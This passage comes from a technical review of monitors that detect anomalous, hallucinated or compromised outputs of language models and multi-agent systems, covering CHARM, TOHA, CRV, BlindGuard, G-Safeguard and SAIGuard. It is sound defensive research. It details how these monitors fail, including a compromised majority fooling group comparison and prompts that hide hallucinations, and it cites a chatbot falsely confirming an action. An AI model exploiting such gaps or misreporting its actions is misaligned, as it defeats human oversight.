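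Mallen and Belrose (2023) created a test for detecting outputs unlike the training data, using "quirky" models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. But the normal prompts used the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by responding to the unfamiliar name alone.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by making the normal test cases unfamiliar too. They used 16 names for normal behaviour and 16 for quirky behaviour. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the normal names, then tested them on hard questions with the other names. A good detector had to flag only the quirky behaviour, not the new names or the harder questions.

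Performance varied widely between tasks. Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic. For science questions, more than 99% of the reference answers were "true" and more than 99% of the test answers were "false", a harmless change that affected normal and quirky cases alike. On these questions, the best AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.64, and several detectors scored below 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors averaged 0.49 for questions about city populations, although the model had learned the quirky behaviour.

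In the experiments EleutherAI describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, changing the formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby reference points. More mechanistic methods estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, but none consistently beat methods that used only activations.

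The distance between the normal and quirky cases in the activations mattered more, but measuring it requires labelled examples of the quirk. In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI calls the results discouraging because a model can develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and the group gave the work a lower priority.

### One output at a time or a whole batch

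Johnston and colleagues also compared inductive ("online") with transductive ("offline") detection. The online detectors used only the trusted reference data, while the offline detectors also used the test batch, without labels showing which cases were quirky.

| Model | Best online AUROC | Offline AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.852 | 0.936, 0.828 and 0.778 for three methods |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.791 for one method |

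The best offline method, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the reference data has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. If quirky cases form a separate group, they increase the batch's variance in that direction, and the method gives more weight to distances along it. This addresses the main weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't identify which of thousands of directions matter.

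The other two offline methods did worse on Mistral than the best online one, so access to the batch does not guarantee better results. The gap on Mistral may also be smaller than it looks, because EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the same project, reports 0.87 for the best online method.

By the same account, a batch should help when it contains many examples of a few kinds of anomaly, because the examples reveal a common direction, but not when every anomaly is different. The quirky models suit batch scoring well because each has a single odd way of answering and uses it often.

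As with label propagation, rare failures are hard to detect in ordinary traffic. If a share p of the batch lies d standard deviations from the rest in some direction, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. With d = 4 and half the batch quirky, the variance rises from 1 to 5, which is easy to detect. If one output in 10,000 is quirky, it rises only to 1.0016. An operator would have to narrow the batch first, for example to the runs of one agent or to conversations that another monitor has flagged.

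*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a similar comparison to groups of AI agents. A language model summarises each agent's actions, and the system looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group than in the others. An analyst has to judge whether these actions are harmful, but doesn't have to describe the misbehaviour in advance. The system is meant to help people decide what to monitor, a step that comes before scoring individual outputs.

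## Graphs built from a single output

A monitor can build a separate graph from each output, usually with the tokens as nodes and the attention between them as edges. A frozen network or formula then turns the graph into a score. A token's score may depend on other tokens in the same conversation, but not on those in other conversations. Such monitors are therefore inductive, unlike GraphSAGE when its edges join different outputs.

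Most of the research concerns hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the supplied text doesn't support. In a contextual hallucination, the prompt contains the right information but the model still writes something else. The false confirmation about the to-do list resembles this, because the error message was in the conversation when the chatbot wrote its answer. But the tests cover mistakes in question answering, summaries and mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about deception.

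### The lookback ratio

*Lookback Lens*, a monitor that *Lookback Lens* (2024) introduced, uses only attention. It rests on the idea that a token is more likely to be a hallucination if the model attended mainly to its own answer while writing it. For each attention head, let P be the average attention per prompt token and R the average attention per token of the answer so far. Then

lookback ratio = P / (P + R)

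Suppose the prompt has two tokens, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The answer so far also has two tokens, an earlier one with a weight of 0.3 and the latest with a weight of 0.1. The average prompt weight, P, is 0.3 and the average answer weight, R, is 0.2, so the ratio P / (P + R) is 0.6. If the prompt tokens had received 0.2 in total and the answer tokens 0.8, the ratio would have been 0.2.

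Llama 2 7B, an open model used in several of the tests, has 1,024 attention heads, so it gives 1,024 ratios per token. A linear classifier combines them into a score. In the original tests, this classifier transferred between question answering and summarization better than one that used the model's activations.

### How CHARM scores an answer

Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, replaced the fixed ratio with a graph neural network called CHARM. It scores an answer in six steps:

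1. Every token in the prompt and the answer becomes a node.
2. An edge links a token to an earlier one if at least one attention head gives the pair a weight above a cut-off, normally 0.05. The edge carries the weights from all heads, with any at or below the cut-off set to zero, and a marker showing whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the answer. CHARM leaves out edges between two prompt tokens.
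3. Each node starts with the attention that its token pays to itself in every head. Developers can add the token's activations from one or more layers.
4. One to three rounds of message passing update the nodes.
5. If the monitor has to score the whole answer, it averages the nodes' vectors. If it has to score each token, it skips this step.
6. A small network turns each remaining vector into a score.

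The update in step 4 is

hᵢ ← up(hᵢ, average over j of msg(hⱼ, aᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ))

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i, and j runs over the earlier tokens that i has an edge to. The attention weights on the edge are aᵢⱼ, and the marker is pᵢⱼ. A small network, msg, computes a message from each of these earlier tokens. CHARM averages the messages, and another small network, up, combines the average with hᵢ. Training sets the weights of both networks, which then stay frozen.

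With more than one round of message passing, information can travel through intermediate tokens. When the chatbot writes "list", it may attend mostly to the word "added", which it wrote a moment earlier. The lookback ratio records only that the chatbot attended to its own answer. After two rounds, the vector for "list" can also reflect whether the chatbot attended to the error message when it processed "added".

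CHARM can reproduce the lookback ratio in a single round if the cut-off is zero and the messages are summed instead of averaged. The msg network copies each attention weight into a prompt slot or an answer slot, depending on the marker, and puts a 1 in the matching counter. In the example above, the sums are 0.6 from two prompt tokens and 0.3 from one earlier answer token. The up network then adds the latest token's attention to itself, which brings the answer sum to 0.4 from two tokens. Dividing each sum by its counter gives P = 0.3 and R = 0.2, so the ratio is 0.6.

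Frasca and colleagues prove that suitable weights can approximate the ratio as closely as desired for text up to any fixed maximum length. But training may not find those weights, and the proof doesn't cover the 0.05 cut-off they used in most experiments. A head's attention weights add up to one, so fewer than 20 tokens can exceed 0.05 in any head. In a thousand-token prompt, the cut-off therefore removes nearly all the terms that make up P.

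### What the graph adds

CHARM distinguished hallucinated tokens from the rest in summaries of news articles with an AUROC of 0.754. Frasca and colleagues separately trained and tuned a version without the graph, and it scored 0.708. The graph helped less on mathematics problems, where CHARM also used activations. CHARM scored 0.817 there with the graph and 0.806 without it.

Removing the edges also removes every attention weight between different tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of message passing. *Lookback Lens* uses those weights without learned message passing and scored 0.744 on the same summaries. Most of the gain from 0.708 to 0.754 may therefore come from the attention weights themselves. On question answering, CHARM's lead over *Lookback Lens* was larger, at 0.748 against 0.719.

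*TDGNet* (2026) reports a much larger effect for diffusion language models, which revise a whole text over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. Without edges, its graph monitor did little better than guessing on every dataset.

Adding activations to CHARM raised its AUROC from 0.704 to 0.778 on a test of gender bias but lowered it from 0.754 to 0.709 on the news summaries. Frasca and colleagues suspect the extra input gave the network more shortcuts to fit on the summaries.

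CHARM did transfer to longer texts. After training on summarisation examples of up to about 1,200 tokens, it scored 0.745 on longer ones of up to about 2,700, almost the same as before.

### From questions to summaries and back

Changing the task reduced the monitors' performance more than changing the length did. Frasca and colleagues trained three monitors on either question answering or summaries and tested them on both. All the answers came from Llama 2 7B. The table gives the AUROC.

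| Monitor | Summaries, trained on summaries | Summaries, trained on questions | Questions, trained on questions | Questions, trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.713 | 0.634 | 0.730 | 0.638 |
| *Lookback Lens* | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.620 |
| CHARM | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.655 |

CHARM was the best monitor on both familiar tasks, but its score fell by 0.113 when it moved from questions to summaries and by 0.093 in the other direction. On summaries it fell behind *Lookback Lens*, perhaps because a flexible network can learn more that is specific to its training task, but that doesn't explain why *Lookback Lens* came last in the other direction. Averaged over both transfers, *Lookback Lens* scored 0.653, CHARM 0.648 and the probe 0.636. Two transfers on one model are too few to rank the monitors, but these results show no sign that CHARM's advantage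 on familiar data carries over to a new task.

Other graph monitors have been compared mainly with competing methods. *CausalGaze* (2026) trains on one dataset, tests on the others, and reports an average F1 score 3.6% higher than that of HaluGNN, another graph monitor. TDGNet transferred better than methods that use only activations, but its average score on unseen datasets was only 0.59 to 0.62 even with the best training dataset.

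### Fixed formulas on attention graphs

One way to keep a learned network from picking up too much from its training task is to have it learn less. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) takes this approach with TOHA, which scores answers that are based on documents in the prompt. TOHA treats one minus the attention weight as the distance between two tokens and sets all distances within the prompt to zero. It then finds the minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of edges that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The score for one attention head is the forest's total length divided by the number of answer tokens.

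Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a prompt token a weight of 0.9, so its distance from the prompt is 0.1. The second gives at most 0.3 to any prompt token and 0.6 to the first answer token, so its shortest connection is to the first answer token, with a length of 0.4. The score is (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. A higher score means the answer is less closely tied to the prompt.

TOHA has no network to train. It uses about 100 labelled answers to choose up to ten heads whose scores best separate hallucinations from sound answers, then averages those heads' scores. Bazarova and colleagues found that some heads stood out on every dataset they compared, and that many of these specialise in copying text from earlier in the context. This gives some reason to expect the chosen heads to transfer, since a head that copies from documents should do so whatever the documents are about.

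On Mistral 7B, TOHA's AUROC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On Llama 2 13B, TOHA scored higher on all five datasets than a linear probe trained on the same number of labelled answers, although the difference on news summaries was only 0.01.

Bazarova and colleagues also chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on another. They found no statistically significant loss for two sets of summaries, but this is weak evidence that the heads transfer well. TOHA's AUROC on the news summaries was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over five runs. If the transferred scores varied as much, the AUROC would have to fall by about 0.13, to below guessing, for the loss to be significant in a standard test comparing five original runs with five transferred ones.

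Spectral scores summarise the graph by the largest eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix formed by subtracting the attention weights from a diagonal matrix of each token's total attention. A classifier takes these eigenvalues as input. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), the eigenvalues differed significantly between hallucinated and sound answers in more attention heads than did an earlier score based on each token's attention to itself. When Frasca and colleagues tested the spectral method on questions about films, it scored 0.729 and CHARM scored 0.803.

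*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of curvature to find bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. In hallucinated answers, tokens attended too much to themselves or spread their attention thinly over the context, especially in the last layer. Such a pattern still has to be checked on new data, but this is easier than checking the weights of a neural network because a person can describe the pattern.

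### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features inside a model contributed to a particular token. It estimates what information the model used and whether that information affected the token, while attention weights show only where the model could have taken information from.

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block that processes every token separately, and its internal numbers are hard to interpret. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced each of these blocks in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active for any token. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.

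The nodes of the attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. To find the edges, an algorithm works backwards from the next token and keeps the strongest contributions. It holds the attention weights fixed at the values they had when the model ran, which makes the rest of the calculation linear, so the contributions add up. If a multiplication feature adds 2 to the model's raw score for the token "98" and another feature adds 1, their edges to that token have weights of 2 and 1. Because attention is fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. The graph also relies on transcoders, which only approximate the original model.

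Zhao and colleagues used these graphs in a verifier called CRV, which checks each step of a model's written reasoning. CRV builds a graph at the last token of the step, discards the least influential parts, and calculates statistics including the number of active features, how strongly they are active, which layers they are in, and how densely the graph is connected. An ordinary classifier uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

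On arithmetic, CRV had an AUROC of 0.925. The next best method, at 0.765, was energy, a score computed from the model's raw outputs without any training. Linear probes scored only 0.542, but they may have been an unusually weak baseline. On two of the three tasks, the best layer for the probe was the one at the start, before the model has processed the text.

Even 0.925 would mean many false alarms in use. At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, CRV also flags 37% of correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so CRV would raise about 32 false alarms for every error it catches.

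The graph's shape mattered least. Removing the statistics on connections and paths lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.883.

The graphs can help explain an error as well as detect it. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and its graph showed a strongly active multiplication feature. When Zhao and colleagues switched this feature off, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer.

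### Generalisation or coverage?

Zhao and colleagues tested each version of CRV on the tasks it hadn't been trained on. School maths here means GSM8K, a collection of word problems, and the baseline is the best method that needs no training.

| Tested on | Baseline | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on school maths | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
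| Boolean logic | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.759 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| School maths | 0.626 | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean logic, beat the baseline, and two were worse than guessing. The monitor trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on school maths, although those problems also involve arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different traces in different tasks.

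Training on all three tasks restored performance on arithmetic and school maths and recovered about half the loss on Boolean logic, with the loss calculated from the average of the two transfers. This shows that one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but not that it can generalise to an unseen kind, because the training data included examples of every task in the test. The published results don't include a leave-one-dataset-out test, which would check for that.

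Examples from the other tasks may have helped a little beyond adding coverage. On school maths, the combined version scored higher than the version trained on school maths alone, but only by 0.004, and it did slightly worse on the study's two other measures. Checkervarty's probes showed a similar pattern for instruction following, where examples of one fault did little to help with the others.

### When the right documents don't help

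Chatbots often answer from documents that a search has added to the prompt, and they can be wrong even when the documents contain the right answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three datasets. The questions required combining facts from several passages.

Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections than graphs of incorrect answers, and their information flow depended less on a single central node. Incorrect answers relied more on the model's early layers, which suggests that the model matched words in the documents to the question without combining the evidence. The differences appeared on all three datasets and in two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. However, longer answers can have longer paths, so answer length may explain part of the difference.

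Guo and colleagues then trained a graph neural network to classify the answers. On average, its accuracy was 11.5% higher than when the model that gave the answers was asked whether they were correct. They trained and tested a separate detector on each dataset, so this result doesn't measure transfer. The consistent differences between the graphs make transfer among the three datasets plausible, but all three contain the same kind of question. CRV failed to transfer between different kinds of reasoning, which is a larger change.

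### Cost and access

CHARM's network took about a thousandth of a second per answer, while a method that generates ten more answers and compares them took about six seconds. On question answering, raising the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.05 reduced the network's average memory use from 1,177 to 104 megabytes without reducing its accuracy.

These figures don't include the resources needed to obtain the attention weights. A model computes the weights anyway, but fast implementations avoid storing them all. For a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 1,024 heads produces about 225 million weights that CHARM might need, which take up roughly 0.45 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a prompt of 900,000 tokens, like the long ones in the Gemini tests, the weights would take up nearly 370 gigabytes. A system could apply the cut-off while computing the weights and discard most of them, but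 that would require changing the software that runs the model. A linear probe needs only one list of activations per token.

Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more compute than simpler methods. They trained its transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text using 32 high-end processors, and every reasoning step needs its own attribution graph. They present CRV as a research tool, not as a monitor for live traffic. A company might still use it to investigate a few answers that a simpler monitor had flagged.

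All these monitors need access to the model's internals, so the company that runs the model can use them, but a customer or outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can't. A trained monitor is also specific to its model. Each number on a CHARM edge belongs to a particular attention head, so CHARM's network can't run on a model with a different number of heads. *CHORD* (2026) addresses this by spreading every model's activations over a vector of the same length before it builds the graph. *LEMON* (2026) applies attention-based monitoring to new models without further training.

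Attackers may not need access to a model's internals to evade a graph monitor. Bazarova and colleagues warn that someone could write prompts that change the attention pattern and so hide a hallucination from TOHA.

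## Graphs that link many outputs or agents

Other monitors use graphs whose nodes are whole outputs or AI agents instead of tokens, so an output's score depends partly on other outputs.

### A graph of statements

Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024) presented an early monitor of this kind in *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. They collected 11 statements for each of 2,000 biomedical questions. One was the true answer from an existing dataset. A version of Llama 2 13B wrote the other ten, two meant to be true and eight meant to mislead, like the wrong options in a multiple-choice exam.

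BERT, an older language model, turned each statement into an embedding. An edge joined two statements if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.85. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. About 26 million of the 240 million possible pairs exceeded this threshold, so the average statement had roughly 2,400 neighbours.

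The researchers then trained a graph attention network, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. During training, they removed every edge between a training statement and a held-out one. They scored new statements by adding them to the graph and running the frozen network over it once.

On the test statements, the network had an average recall of 0.51 across four classes, against 0.37 for a classifier that used only each statement's embedding. Both used embeddings from an extra training step that moves statements with the same label closer together. One class is hallucinations, and the other three are kinds of true statement: the dataset's own answer, the model's answer with the source text, and the model's answer without it. Guessing would score 0.25. The average recall partly reflects how well the network could tell where a true statement came from, so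 it isn't the share of hallucinations the network caught.

The test was also easier than real use would be. Nonkes and colleagues split the data at random by statement, with 70% going into training, so answers to the same question could end up in both the training and test sets. For a typical test statement, seven of the ten other answers to the same question were in the training set. Both classifiers could learn from those answers, but only the graph network could also compare the test statement with them when scoring it. An answer to a new question would have no such related answers in the graph. Splitting the data by question would have shown how much of the network's lead remained without them.

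Nonkes and colleagues tested two more datasets, but they built a new graph and trained a new network for each, so those results don't measure transfer either. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the network labelled 64.7% of claims correctly, compared with 68.2% for a system that could look up evidence in Wikipedia.

Like GraphSAGE, this monitor has only one of the three properties of transductive scoring: a new statement's score depends on which other new statements are present.

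Nonkes and colleagues say that the difficulty of adding nodes hinders real-time use. Before it can pass any messages, the system has to compare each new statement with all of the roughly 22,000 stored ones. The work for one new statement grows in proportion to the size of the store, and the work for a whole graph grows with the square of its size. They overstate this growth when they describe it as exponential.

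The nodes also contain too little information to detect some faults. The researchers left out TruthfulQA, a well-known test of false beliefs, because whether its answers are true depends on the question. The false confirmation about the to-do list poses the same problem, since it is worded like an honest one.

### Groups of agents

When several AI agents work on a task together, their messages form a graph without a similarity threshold. The batch is also small and complete at the end of each round, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for it to fill.

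*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph to find compromised agents, those an attacker has influenced through their instructions, tools or memory. After each round, a text encoder turns what each agent has written into an embedding for its node, and the messages between two agents into an embedding for their edge. A graph neural network combines these embeddings and estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The system then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

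G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of normal and compromised agents. As with GraphSAGE, the frozen network can run on larger groups than it was trained on. In tests on such groups, it lowered the attack success rate by 20 to 39 percentage points. This rate is roughly the share of agents that give a wrong answer or do what the attacker wants, so ordinary mistakes would keep it above zero even with a perfect monitor.

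Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, removed the need for labelled attacks. Their monitor trains only on groups of normal agents and makes its own bad examples by adding noise to some of the embeddings:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here x is an agent's embedding, ε is a random vector, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The noise therefore has a random direction and is α times as long as the embedding, with α set to 0.8. A small network combines the agent's own embedding, the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average for the whole group into one vector, z. Training makes the vectors of normal agents similar to one another and different from the noisy ones.

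BlindGuard then scores each agent by how little it resembles the group:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum runs over all N agents, including agent i, and sim is cosine similarity. A higher score means the agent is more suspicious. As with the graph of statements, the weights are frozen, but each score depends on the other nodes present.

### An attack type missing from training

G-Safeguard was the better monitor when its training data included labelled examples of the attack type. In tests by Miao and colleagues, its AUROC was at least 0.94, while BlindGuard's ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The researchers then trained G-Safeguard on agents with manipulated instructions and tested it on agents with tampered memories. The table gives the AUROC for memory attacks for each of four network shapes.

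| Network shape | G-Safeguard, trained on memory attacks | G-Safeguard, trained on manipulated instructions | BlindGuard | BlindGuard's formula, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.947 | 0.596 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Tree | 0.938 | 0.604 | 0.787 | 0.714 |
| Star | 0.964 | 0.640 | 0.756 | 0.716 |
| Random | 0.956 | 0.604 | 0.782 | 0.747 |

Without labels for the attack it was tested on, G-Safeguard did only a little better than guessing. The last column shows results from applying BlindGuard's scoring formula directly to embeddings from an existing text encoder. This untrained monitor also beat G-Safeguard on every shape, and BlindGuard's training added 0.4 to 7 points. BlindGuard's success on the unseen attack therefore seems to come mostly from comparing agents in the same conversation, and less from the artificial noise. The evidence covers only one pair of attack types, so G-Safeguard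 might transfer better between more similar attacks.

Changing the network's shape did less harm. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on random networks of five densities and tested it on shapes such as chains and stars, which rarely arise at random. In one test on a chain, it cut the attack success rate after three rounds from 45.9% to 27.5%. BlindGuard's AUROC, averaged over six sets of attacks, ranged from 0.76 on trees to 0.84 on stars. Miao and colleagues don't specify the training groups' shapes, so these results show that BlindGuard works on several shapes but not that it transfers to a new one.

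The tests also gave both monitors the number of compromised agents, which an operator would not know. Every group had exactly three, and the monitors flagged the three agents with the highest scores. When Miao and colleagues used a threshold for BlindGuard instead, the results stayed similar in most tests, but in the star network the success rate of memory attacks rose from 9.3% to 15.7%.

A monitor that always flags three agents produces three false alarms in every group without an attack. Miao and colleagues found that attack-free groups answered questions about as accurately with BlindGuard as without it. This suggests that false alarms do little damage, at least on questions that the groups already got right 90% to 100% of the time, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms there are.

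*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) sets a harder test for both monitors. Its malicious inputs have the same format and style as harmless ones, so a monitor can't rely on conspicuous wording. Its measures include the false-positive rate.

### When normal agents are outnumbered

BlindGuard measures only how much an agent differs from its current group, without comparing it to stored examples of normal agents. This can fail when several compromised agents behave alike.

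An idealised case shows how. Suppose a group has five agents, and any two of their vectors are either identical, with a similarity of 1, or unrelated, with a similarity of 0. Four agents are normal and identical, and one is compromised:

normal agent: −(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = −0.8

compromised agent: −(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = −0.2

The compromised agent has the higher score, as it should. Now suppose only two agents are normal and the other three are compromised and identical:

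normal agent: −(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = −0.4

compromised agent: −(0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = −0.6

The normal agents now look more suspicious than the compromised ones. The AUROC has dropped from 1 to 0, and a system that cut off the top-scoring agents would remove the two normal ones first. If all five agents were compromised in the same way, each would score −1, the least suspicious score possible.

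The failure occurs only if the compromised agents are numerous and agree with each other. If the three compromised agents went wrong in unrelated ways, each would score −0.2 and the normal agents would score −0.4, so the ranking would be correct. A normal agent can also stand out for a good reason. One software tester among four programmers could score −0.2, the same as the lone compromised agent in the first case.

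Real agents are never this uniform, but Miao and colleagues describe related errors by BlindGuard in their transcripts. It flagged harmless agents that formatted a calculation unusually, and it missed compromised agents whose replies were on topic and sounded plausible.

Compromised agents can also become a majority during a conversation, because wrong answers spread. In one test with agents based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate without a monitor rose from 41% after the first round to 75% after the third. With BlindGuard it rose from 29% to 46%, and with G-Safeguard from 19% to 21%. The majority failure may explain part of BlindGuard's rise, although G-Safeguard already had a lower rate after the first round. Operators who rely on comparing agents within the group should do so early, before wrong answers spread.

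XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, has the same weakness. It measures each agent's distance from the group's average, which the researchers call the theme of the conversation. They state that they assume most agents in a conversation are benign. In the example with three compromised agents, if the vectors have length 1 and unrelated ones are at right angles, the compromised agents are closer to the average (0.57) than the normal ones are (0.85).

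XG-Guard improves detection when the assumption holds. It scores individual tokens as well as whole replies, so a few harmful words in an otherwise normal reply can affect the result. Across the same kinds of attack and network shape, its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.996, while BlindGuard's ranged from 0.56 to 0.94. The token scores also show an operator which words contributed most to an alarm, though the monitor sometimes highlights punctuation.

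The way the monitor combines its two scores matters a great deal:

final score = s + Cov(s, t) × t

Here s is an agent's score for the whole reply and t is its score from the tokens, both after rescaling. The covariance, Cov(s, t), is positive if the two scores tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When it is negative, the formula reverses the token scores. When Pan and colleagues took a simple average instead, the AUROC on tool attacks fell from about 0.99 to 0.48. But the formula always aligns the token scores with the score for the whole reply, so it can't correct the ranking when a compromised majority has already shifted that score.

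The rescaling uses the mean and standard deviation over a batch of conversations, so if an operator scores several groups together, an agent's score can depend on agents it has never exchanged messages with.

### A fixed reference for normal behaviour

A monitor can avoid the majority failure by comparing agents with normal conversations from training. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for each message before the recipient reads it. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the states of each agent and the whole group. A second network then tries to reconstruct those estimated states. Because it was trained only on normal conversations, a large reconstruction error suggests that something is abnormal.

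The threshold comes from errors on normal conversations:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the errors from their median. A few extreme errors hardly affect it, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation of a bell curve. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal ones would exceed the threshold. SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for any agent or for the whole group is too large, so a group of eight gets nine checks and a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%. The real rate could be higher, because squared errors usually include more very large values than a bell curve.

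Because this threshold is fixed, three identical compromised agents will all trigger alarms if their errors exceed it, no matter how few normal agents remain. The current group still affects these errors somewhat, because the first network combines the states of neighbouring agents.

Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight agents with three attacks each. The average attack success rate across four attack types and four network shapes was 34.6% without a defence, 20.3% with BlindGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard, 16.5% with XG-Guard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Much of SAIGuard's lead comes from memory attacks, where its rate was 3.4% and XG-Guard's was 39.0%. The two were close on manipulated instructions, at 8.5% and 9.1%.

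These rates depend on when a monitor acts as well as how accurately it detects attacks. SAIGuard can block a message before it affects other agents, while the other monitors act only after a compromised agent has replied. An equally accurate monitor that acted later would have a higher attack success rate.

Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard detected memory attacks with a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 99.0%. Without the step that simulates how a message spreads, precision was 95.2% and recall 96.7%, so the graph helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on it. The high precision depends on how common attacks were in the test. If three in eight test messages were harmful, as the set-up suggests, the false-positive rate was about 1%. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of about 9%.

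### Harmless newcomers

A fixed reference can also cause false alarms when normal behaviour changes, for instance when a company adds an agent with a new role. In a graph, these false alarms can spread to nearby nodes. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in detectors for fraud and other anomalies in shopping, social and financial networks. New but harmless nodes received high anomaly scores, and the scores of familiar nodes near them rose too.

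Message passing explains the second effect. Suppose again that a frozen network gives equal weight to a node's own raw score and its neighbours' average. If a familiar node and all its neighbours have raw scores of 0.1, the node's final score is 0.1. If harmless new nodes with raw scores of 0.9 replace half the neighbours, the neighbours' average rises to 0.5 and the node's final score rises to 0.3. In the experiments, scores rose more for nodes with a larger share of new neighbours. They rose slightly even for nodes with no new neighbours, because the effect can travel through several links.

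TUNE leaves the detector frozen and corrects its input. A small network adds a correction to each node's features. TUNE has no labels to train this network, so it computes each node's vector with and without message passing and trains the network to bring the two closer together. Some difference is expected because normal neighbours also contribute information, so another component learns to predict what they would have added. It learns this from nodes that look clearly normal both with and without message passing.

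TUNE raised the average AUROC in all 24 combinations of three detectors and eight datasets, with a median gain of about 3 points. One detector improved from 0.834 to 0.922 on Amazon data and from 0.504 to 0.632 on data from a question-and-answer site. Three earlier methods for adapting graph networks often made detection worse. Like realignment after a model update, TUNE is a smaller change than retraining, but it is still strongly transductive because it fits its correction to the same nodes that the detector then scores.

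The correction can't distinguish harmless unfamiliar nodes from harmful ones, so it might also make a new kind of harmful node look normal. The tests don't settle whether it does. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues kept one cluster of harmless nodes out of training but did not hold out a separate kind of anomaly. They also did not test TUNE on the outputs of AI models, where a new fault and a new harmless behavior may well appear at the same time.

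## Language-model monitors given a description of a new behaviour

A monitor that is itself a language model can read a description of a new kind of misbehaviour when it scores an output. The score becomes

score = f(x, r)

where x is the output, r is a written policy of one or more rules, and f is the frozen model. Changing r can change the score of every output. The scoring is still inductive, because no output's score depends on the other new outputs.

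### Built-in categories and written policies

Most guard models learn a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so a new policy requires retraining. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the content as input, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version judged a text correctly under all of several policies 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from.

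Many harms are specific to one company. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. The researchers trained their guard model, also called DynaGuard, on 40,000 policies assembled from about 5,000 rules. They tested it on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with rules that don't occur in training. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with built-in categories to which developers can add their own, had an F1 score of only 13.1% on this test.

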